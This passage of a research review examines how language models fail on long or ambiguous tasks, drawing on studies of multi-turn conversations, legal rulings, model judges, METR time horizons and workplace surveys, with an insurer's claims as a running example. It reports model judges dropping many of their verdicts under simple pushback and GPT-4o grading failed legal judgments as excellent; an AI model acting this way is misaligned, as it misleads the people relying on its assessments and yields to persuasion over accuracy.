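In practice, missing information often arrives later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the later study of delegated documents, examined this case. It split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics. One problem asks how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how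 long it will be before he is ready. A simulated user then reveals one fact per message.

By the end, the model has all the information it needs, so missing information can't explain a failure. The model may answer after any message, and the conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, which makes the test lenient in one respect. Yet across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, they scored 95% as high as with the complete instruction, so the rewording can't be the main cause of the drop.

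Most of the loss was in consistency. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep their first answers when new facts arrived. This resembles the wrong count that persisted through Serval's ledger.

Repeating the facts only partly restored performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the facts one by one, 77% when a final message restated them all, and 91% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. If an insurer discovers halfway through a claim that the agent lacked a rule, it should probably restart the claim with complete instructions instead of sending a correction.

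Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, where the average loss was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Targeted training can help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy on split instructions from 45% to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

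### Length and ambiguity in the same experiment

Most studies that compare clear and unclear versions of the same task don't vary its length, so they can't show whether missing information does more harm in a long procedure than in a short one. Pu and colleagues varied how much information was missing, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 61% of tool-use tasks with one piece missing and 39% with two. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces each. Splitting them into two was enough to lower performance, and further splitting made little difference. Neither of these comparisons changed the length of the work.

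*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) comes closer to comparing the same task under clear and unclear instructions. Each question requires linking two to four facts, such as finding who created a programme and then where that person was born. Ten models received each question both whole and in pieces, along with documents from a search system. The score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer.

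| Facts in the chain | Whole question | Question in pieces | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0 | 33.8 | 16% |
| 3 | 31.6 | 29.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 12% |

Going from two facts to four halved the score, whereas delivering the question in pieces lowered it by at most a sixth. The loss from delivering the question in pieces did not grow with the length of the chain. The fork model predicts roughly this if misreadings and slips are independent, because a gap then removes the same share of successes at any length. But the evidence is weak, because four facts are far fewer than 240 steps, the longer questions concern different subjects, and some of the loss comes from the search system.

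The length of a task may also matter because a clarification can arrive too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied when an agent received missing information in workflows of up to hundreds of actions. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had completed 10% of the run, while an answer about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking was worse than never asking. By these proportions, an agent handling a 240-step claim would need an answer about the goal by around step 24. In 300 sessions where agents could choose when to ask, no leading model asked in the best window.

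None of these experiments makes an exact procedure ten times longer and leaves the same rule unspecified in both the short and long versions. An insurer could run this test on its own closed claims. It would give the model 6-item and 60-item claims, with and without the rule about part years, and compare the model's payouts with the known ones.

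## Judgments on which experts disagree

In those experiments, somebody always knew the missing answer. For example, whoever wrote the insurer's rules can say how to count part years. But nobody can settle in the same way whether the leak in the flooded flat was sudden or gradual. Anyone testing a model on such decisions needs another way to score them and a measure of how consistently people make them.

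### Scoring without an answer key

The simplest method is to compare the model with experts. Suppose two handlers decide the same 100 claims and agree on 70. A model that matches the first handler on 70 claims does as well by this measure as the second handler, so its 30 disagreements with the first are not necessarily failures. If the handlers also disagreed with each other on those 30 claims, the model matches the second handler on all 100. But if the handlers agreed on those 30, the model contradicted both of them each time and matches the second handler on only 40 claims. An evaluator should therefore compare the model with each expert and look separately at the cases on which the experts agree.

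With a larger panel, the evaluator can also use the spread of answers. Medical educators do this in script concordance tests, which assess decisions under uncertainty. The test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The panel's most popular answer earns a full point, and any other answer earns its number of votes divided by the number for the most popular answer. If six of ten clinicians choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns a full point, +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth. The clinicians would average about 0.77 on this question, and a model's score means little without that comparison. The method also rewards conformity, since a model that always gave the most popular answer would get full marks, which few panel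 members would.

Another approach is to check whether the decision stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the question or the order of the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) applies this approach to legal disputes, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Stronger and weaker models argued each side, and the researchers measured how much the quality of the advocate affected the decision. They don't treat perfect stability as the goal, since a judge should be open to argument without being so easily persuaded that the side with the better lawyer wins.

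When a model's output is a written judgment, experts can grade it without knowing who wrote it, ideally mixed in with human work. This keeps their opinions about machines from affecting the grades, but fluent writing can still impress them.

### Judges and models on the same case

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case they used, a passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

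Half of the versions use a fixed rule from Wyoming, under which the judge applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half use an open standard from South Dakota, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied the pair's home state and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

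The judges followed the law, as the experimenters understood it, 52% of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on either, but the judges did seem reluctant to limit the victim's compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
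| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

If the four versions of each kind count equally, the judges complied with the fixed rule about 77% of the time and with the open standard about 45%, although the difference was not statistically significant in Posner and Saran's direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also did better under the rule, but GPT-4.1 always complied with the standard and never with the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the shared home state whatever the doctrine required. It failed by ignoring a clear rule, although applying one should be safe according to the rule of thumb.

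GPT-5's perfect score is easier to interpret under the rule than under the standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard gives only one right answer, since the legal materials allow exceptions. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas, and dismissed the shared home state as trivial. If that reading is legitimate, the judge made no mistake, and GPT-5's score under the standard measures its agreement with Posner and Saran.

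The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. And the 200 runs cover only eight versions of one case, so they are closer to asking one person repeatedly than to asking 200 judges.

Other experiments found that models apply the law more strictly than people do. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. The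 models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

Instructions may therefore determine more of the judgment than their writer intends. If one insurer tells a model to "apply the policy wording" and another tells it to "reach a fair outcome", they could get opposite decisions on the corroded pipe, even if each gets the same decision very consistently.

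### Asking again

Models are less consistent on harder legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US appeal cases in which one judge dissented. They changed the names, gave the best arguments for each side, and asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, with the temperature set to zero. They called a question unstable if at least one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tested the reasoning model o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 28% of those.

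These models date from 2024, but the reason for their instability is still informative. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model had given the competing arguments different weight, as the judges in the original case had done. Question length had no detectable effect on stability for Claude 3.5 or GPT-4o, but all the questions were between 439 and 963 words long.

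The models agreed with the court's decision in only 46% to 54% of their answers, which is close to chance, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had chosen cases that divided the court. When a panel splits two to one, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees. A randomly chosen member is in the majority two-thirds of the time, but only because that member's own vote helped to create the majority. A new judge who saw the same five-paragraph summary might do little better than the models. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable model but agreed with the court no more often than GPT-4o.

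Stability was much higher in other tests. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models, again including GPT-4o, judged the same items five times at temperature zero, and their repeated verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time. Part of the difference comes from how stability is measured. One odd answer in 20 makes a question unstable by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's definition but hardly changes an average rate of agreement.

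A model that gives the same verdict every time it is asked can still change it when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, such as rating toxicity and detecting AI-written text. Simple pushback made the models change between 25% and 71% of their verdicts, depending on the model. When another model tried to persuade them, they changed 62% to 91%. Judged against the tasks' reference answers, the changes almost always did more harm than good. An insurer that lets claimants argue with its model about coverage could therefore pay the most persistent ones. The best single warning sign was a narrow majority in an initial jury vote, so an insurer could use such votes to choose which decisions a person should review.

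The wording of a prompt also affects models' answers, although perhaps less for newer models. Posner and Saran cite experiments by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi in which answers to legal questions depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased. Stein et al. (2026) argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, and call the experimental results that favour them "brittle and frequently arbitrary". In Posner and Saran's own test, GPT-5 still followed the law every time when they told it that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly.

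### An exam for appeal judges

Judges do more than make yes-or-no decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge and a written judgment on a fictional case. The models could search statutes and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the models' judgments by the usual criteria, but only after the human candidates had finished, so the two sets were not mixed together.

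| Task | Result for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test, questions from past years | 88.4% |
| Knowledge test, live 2025 exam | 74% |
| Formal checks on real appeals, such as dates and fees | about 98% of items correct |
| Written judgment, marked by the examiners | 37 out of 100 |
| The same judgment, marked by GPT-4o | 88 out of 100 |

The pass mark for the judgment was 50. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 30, and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 8. Karp and colleagues chose their search method using the same questions that produced the 88.4% score on the knowledge test, so the 74% score on new questions is the better measure.

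The exam supports the rule of thumb less strongly than it first appears to. GPT-4.1 failed at judgment and did individual formal checks almost perfectly, but each appeal needed 16 of these checks. Multiplying its accuracies on the 16 checks gives about 76%, so if the errors were independent, roughly one appeal in four would contain at least one wrong entry.

Many of the faults in the written judgments also had little to do with contested questions. GPT-4.1 named a panel of several members when the case required a single judge, and it mishandled the allocation of costs. Claude 4 Sonnet cited articles that do not exist, though its decision was largely correct. All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. A written judgment is a long task that combines many exact requirements with a contested question, and the models failed at both.

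GPT-4o's marking shows the risk of letting a model evaluate work without human review. It gave all three judgments between 85 and 90 points, although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and the examiners gave one of those judgments only 8. Even the examiners found the models' texts convincing until they checked the reasoning.

These results probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4.1 got half of the decisions in Posner and Saran's study wrong, while GPT-5 got none wrong. The task was to choose between two states' laws, however, so the improvement is weaker evidence of an ability to write a complete judgment.

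### Agreement with whom?

Organisations increasingly use models to judge other models' work, often against written principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how well such judges agree, using more than 300,000 requests they had generated to force a choice between two values. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%.

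Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then received OpenAI's published specification for its models and judged whether those models' responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.42, which implies that two judges would have agreed nearly half the time by chance. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's principles.

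A kappa of 0.42 doesn't show that the models judged badly, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult and no people judged the same responses for comparison. Zhang and colleagues use disagreement mainly as a sign that the text needs revising. When OpenAI's five tested models responded very differently to a request, the judges found all five at fault 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the responses were similar. An insurer could use the same method to find policy clauses that need rewriting before any claimant disputes them.

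High agreement with people can be just as hard to interpret. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a Qwen2.5 model rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts', depending on which quality of the summary was being rated, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

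The crowdworkers' ratings predicted one another well, so they were not random. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the model did, and a model 64 times larger than the smallest one made no difference, so the problem was not a weak model. The two groups apparently paid attention to different things. Narayanan concludes that agreement depends on both the model and the panel it is compared with, not on the cases alone. The evidence covers one dataset and one family of models. Still, an insurer that reports 85% agreement "with humans" should say whether those humans were senior claims handlers or temporary staff.

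In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why judges disagree by having 21 models choose the better of two responses in about 50,000 pairs and compare each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After they excluded two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses, models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the models split 11 to 8 on which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and nearly all rated the other more insightful.

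People showed the same pattern in a small test. Seven raters judged 23 cases, most of them chosen because models had disagreed on them. The raters agreed on the winner in 62% of comparisons and on individual attributes in 92%. They mostly disagreed about how much each attribute should count. Factual accuracy is one exception to the pattern, because models that chose different winners agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more accurate.

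An organisation can set priorities. When Cao and colleagues kept the models' attribute judgments but learned new weights from reference decisions, average agreement with those decisions rose from 66.5% to 72%. Two claims handlers may likewise agree that the pipe burst and that it had been dripping, and disagree only about which fact should decide the claim. An insurer could settle that question once in its policy guidance and then have a model apply the answer.

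### One confident answer

Some critics object when a model settles such questions silently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can pick one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle on one. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

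People also often settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. Models are so cheap and available that one interpretation can spread across a huge number of decisions. Users tend to treat a polished answer as final, whereas they might take a colleague's opinion as a starting point. And a court or medical body has named members and a procedure for challenging its interpretation, while a model usually has neither.

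The critics also argue that unresolved cases are useful. Researchers who sort interview material into themes often put awkward passages in a "miscellaneous" group and later revise their categories to fit them. If a model assigns every passage to a theme, the researchers lose that reason to revise. Similarly, an insurer might rewrite its clause after a run of puzzling leaks, unless a model has already labelled each one "sudden" or "gradual". Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and rests on examples, so it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

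Human judges, the alternative to a model's single answer, are often inconsistent. In one experiment, federal judges given identical files chose different laws, and in another, sympathy for a defendant swayed them. When a person's compensation depends on the choice between $250,000 and $750,000, such disagreement leaves the outcome to the chance of which judge gets the case. Katz and Zamir found far less of this variation among models. They consider consistency generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks.

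One drawback is that a consistent decision-maker applies the same reading to every case. Suppose three of an insurer's ten handlers would refuse claims like the one for the corroded pipe. If the insurer spreads 1,000 such claims evenly among the ten, they refuse 300. A model that always takes the majority's view refuses none, and one that always takes the minority's view refuses all 1,000. Either model treats claimants more equally than the handlers do. But if its reading is wrong, there are no conflicting decisions to compare it with, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

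The value of human disagreement also depends on whether anyone can see it and respond. A dissenting opinion gives the losing side an argument for an appeal, but a claimant can't use a disagreement between two claims handlers who never compare files. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is a reason to keep a person responsible, even if the person decides no better than a model. It doesn't justify arbitrary decisions, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme note that Virginia's highest court removed a judge who had tossed a coin in a custody case.

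An insurer could let a model handle the clear cases and send the contested ones to people, but the model would have to recognise which cases are contested. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeal cases was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in four. The sample is tiny and the model is old.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data provide a larger test, because judges had disagreed on all 500 of their cases. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89% of them, so repeated runs would have flagged only about 11% as contested. Comparing answers from two different models would have worked better, but it would still have missed at least 70% of the cases, since each pair of the three models disagreed on only 21% to 30%.

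## Comparisons across large sets of real work tasks

Most of the tests so far used a small set of tasks or legal cases, often changing one feature at a time. Another approach is to give models hundreds or thousands of different tasks, put them on one scale and look for features associated with failure. This covers far more of what people do at work, but the features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, the claims with the most items to price may also have the least clear facts.

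### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study behind Ord's half-life model, used 170 tasks. In the shortest, the agent only has to say which of four files is a shell script. In a task of about an hour, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script to do it. The longest takes a professional 30 hours. The agents could run code, and software scored the results.

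For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time people need for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The time horizon $h$ is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. For o3, one of the newest models in the study, it was about 110 minutes.

A time horizon measures a task by the minutes a person needs to do it, whereas a horizon length measures it by the number of steps, and the two can differ widely. An hour of debugging may end in a one-line fix, while a clerk might do 200 simple lookups in that time.

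How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. When METR tested repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The easiest repair for the maintainers was adding simple comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed about an hour and a half, and models failed in all 30 attempts. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' did. A senior claims handler's estimate that a task takes five minutes may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can do it, because some of the handler's speed comes from knowledge that isn't in the claim file.

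### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Length doesn't fully explain which tasks agents fail. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked the tasks of a minute or more for 16 "messiness" factors and counted how many applied to each task. Two factors are close to ambiguity. The instructions may not fully explain the scoring, or the agent may have to infer a requirement from the task's purpose. For example, instructions to train an accurate model may not mention that it must also be fast enough to use. Most of the other factors have little to do with ambiguity, such as an environment that changes during the task, a limited number of attempts, or an opponent that exploits mistakes.

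With each additional factor, success was about 8 percentage points lower than length alone predicted. The number of factors explained a quarter of the variation that length did not. But this count gives every factor the same weight, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the two factors related to ambiguity. The researchers acknowledge that they chose factors they expected to trouble current models, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

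The tasks were also fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 messiness factors, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. At 8 points per factor, models would score between 47 and 96 points lower on such a task than on the average METR task. The relationship can't stay linear over that range, so we can't learn much from these data about the messiest work.

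Agents improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, though the messier ones remained harder. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

### A range where length hardly matters

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's later set of 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together:

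$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $j$ solves task $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability and $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian then let average difficulty follow a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, as human time increased.

Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures used. Much of the gain in predictive accuracy came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

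Tasks within this range still differ in difficulty, but how long a task takes humans does little to predict whether models will fail it. The analysis doesn't identify what predicts these failures. The human times are also uncertain because METR had to use expert estimates for 29% of the tasks.

Even less evidence exists for tasks longer than 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that timing people on very long tasks can be impractical and that someone often has to grade the results by hand. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

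High reliability is also difficult to measure. An insurer would want an agent to succeed 95% or 98% of the time before letting it handle payouts unsupervised. To find the task length at which an agent reaches that rate, a tester needs a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring mistakes.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, tested a much wider range of work. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept tasks in which language models could save time. GPT-5 wrote short, concrete cases of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that a model had written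 them. The results cover 60,845 ratings across 6,648 tasks.

The main measure of success was a rating of at least 7, meaning the answer was usable without edits and at least minimally sufficient. Of all answers, 60% met this standard, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These figures average over old and new models. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best models improved from 60% to over 70% on tasks that take an hour and a half.

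Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate fell by only 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to about 53%, when a task took a person ten times longer. They also fitted their curve to METR's data and found a slope four times as steep, which would lower success from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in task length.

The type of job mattered more than this:

| Job family | Success rate | Average human time | Estimated loss when a task is ten times longer |
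|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | None detectable |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | 4 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 7 points |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 3 points |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | None detectable |

*How will AI automation hit*, Murray's summary from MIT's business school, gives a success rate of over 70% for maintenance and repair, but the revised paper gives 69.0%. Both figures cover only text tasks, such as writing up a fault, not physical repairs.

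The low success rate on legal tasks fits the rule of thumb, but ambiguity is only one possible explanation. Each job family had different raters, and lawyers may be harder to satisfy than mechanics. The models may also have gotten exact details wrong, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it cited nonexistent articles in the Polish exam.

Insurance work falls into two of these families. The US classification puts claims adjusters, who investigate claims and decide on coverage, under business and financial operations, and claims-processing clerks under office and administrative support. Success was 8 points lower in the adjusters' family, but its tasks also took about four times as long on average. The difference in length would account for roughly half the gap, based on the overall relationship between task length and success. Both families also include many jobs outside insurance.

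### Why success falls so slowly in the MIT data

The weak effect of length seems to conflict with the laboratory tests, in which accuracy on simple procedures dropped steeply as steps were added. Raters only had to find the work minimally sufficient, but this low standard doesn't seem to explain the difference. The slope was almost the same when the work had to be of average quality, and slightly flatter when it had to be superior.

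Random rating errors don't explain the difference from METR either. Nearly every answer had just one rater, and random mistakes do make a slope look flatter, but raters would have to reverse more than a third of correct verdicts to shrink METR's 26-point drop to 7 points. Raters also estimated the task lengths, and errors in those estimates would flatten the slope too. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

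Errors that raters systematically miss are a bigger concern. A rater who reads a calculation without redoing it may accept a wrong total, and a longer calculation has more places for such an error. The survey could therefore fail to show a decline in accuracy on longer calculations that checking against an answer key would show.

The format of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Each case was about 150 words long and had to contain everything needed to solve it, so an insurance claim with 60 damaged items wouldn't fit. The models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, even when the work would take a person a week. Longer tasks in the survey therefore didn't require proportionally longer procedures from the models. Mertens and colleagues point out that the limit on answers might have hurt performance on longer tasks most, which would make the slope steeper, but most answers were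 well below the limit.

The survey's results on computer work support this explanation. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, yet models lost only 7 points on the survey's computer and mathematical tasks when the tasks were ten times as long. Subject matter alone therefore can't account for METR's steeper slope. METR's agents had to produce something that passed a test, while the models in the survey had to write a short text that a reader found acceptable.

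Mertens and colleagues offer a formal model that shows how the two results could fit together. Suppose a task that takes a person time $T$ contains

$$N = N_0T^\gamma$$

steps that depend on one another, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the steps accumulate with time. The slope of the success curve is then $-\gamma/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the number of steps a model can complete varies. If $\sigma$ is the same in both sets of tasks, $\gamma$ must be four times smaller in the survey. If METR's dependent steps increase in proportion to human time, a survey task that takes ten times longer would have only $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.8, times as many. The data can't show whether $\gamma$ is really smaller or $\sigma$ larger, and the researchers say their findings don't rely on this interpretation. But the model makes clear that success can fall slowly with human time even if it falls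 quickly with the number of dependent steps.

When the slope is flat, someone who needs high reliability gains little by shortening tasks. With METR's slope, making tasks about eight times shorter would raise success from 60% to 80%. With the survey's slope, they would have to be about 4,000 times shorter, which is far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows that most failures in the survey had little to do with length, so splitting the tasks into smaller pieces would probably not prevent them.

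The survey also can't measure the effect of gaps in instructions, because the researchers filtered out cases that lacked necessary information. Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't mean companies can or should automate that share of tasks today. In practice, the necessary information is often incomplete or hard to bring together.

### Agents at work in AI organisations

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks at the company without human help. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The March figures were 23% and 13%.

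Success therefore declined with length, but more slowly than under Ord's half-life model, which would predict 21% for the longer tasks. The decline is still much steeper than in the MIT survey. Starting from a task with a 60% success rate, the three sets of results imply roughly the following:

| Results | How success was determined | Success on a task ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | A worker's rating of a short text | 53% |
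| METR's tasks | An automatic check of the result | 34% |
| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | The company's estimate of work completed without help | 25% |

The last figure is the least certain, because it extrapolates from the difference between two neighbouring groups of tasks to a tenfold increase in length. The estimates for METR and MIT also combine stronger and weaker models. Even so, the comparison is some evidence that, as tasks get longer, success falls more steeply when models must complete the work than when they only write a short answer about it.

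The kind of task made a larger difference than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. These categories don't correspond neatly to judgment and exact procedure. Monitoring a training run requires following measurements and judging whether anything looks wrong. Code for serving models has to work exactly, but writing it also involves design choices. Length may also contribute to the gap if the coding tasks are longer.

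The rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents. If OpenAI's researchers do the work themselves when they expect agents to fail at it, the agents look more capable than they are. If the researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, the rise since March understates the improvement.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that requires more judgment, using regular tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

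Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task in a second round in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An organisation choosing between them by that index would have missed this difference.

The models had trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks. This is an ambiguous judgment, since two competent researchers could reasonably choose different findings. The models' difficulty with it is the clearest support for the rule of thumb in these workplace studies. But the models also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Submitting a first attempt without improving it is partly a failure of procedure, and a harness that required a second draft might make it less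 common. However, the models preferred their own output even to better human work, so a person might have to judge which draft is better.

### When length and ambiguity occur together

In comparisons across tasks, longer tasks can have higher failure rates only because more of them are ambiguous. Suppose a model fails on 5% of an insurer's clear claims and 35% of its ambiguous ones, regardless of length. If 10% of short claims and 90% of long claims are ambiguous, the model will fail on 8% of short claims and 32% of long ones, a fourfold difference due entirely to ambiguity.

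The insurer could detect this only by comparing long and short claims that are equally clear. But if it had 1,000 claims, half of them long, only 50 would be both long and clear. The model would fail on two or three of those, which is too few for a reliable comparison. METR's data have a similar gap. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few short tasks are very messy.

Kwa and colleagues adjusted for task length by comparing each task's success rate with the rate that its length predicted. But Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curve, which gives those predicted rates, fits poorly for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Some of the apparent effect of messiness could come from that poor fit.

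Using human time to represent length is also a problem because people take longer when instructions are unclear. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents. In one version, they replaced the file names with meaningless ones and no longer said which report contained the answer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24. Adjusting for human time would treat this version as a longer task and so remove part of the effect of the missing information.

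In this case, however, giving the model o1 less information raised its success rate from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

A correlation can still help an insurer decide which claims to check. In the invented example, reviewing long claims would find four times as many failures per claim as reviewing short ones, whatever the cause. But splitting the long claims into batches would not prevent any of those failures, while clarifying the policy might.

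## Where failed runs go wrong and who notices

Success rates show how often models fail, but not why. To find out, someone has to read the logs of failed runs step by step. The logs can also show whether anyone or anything caught the error in time.

### A fault near the start

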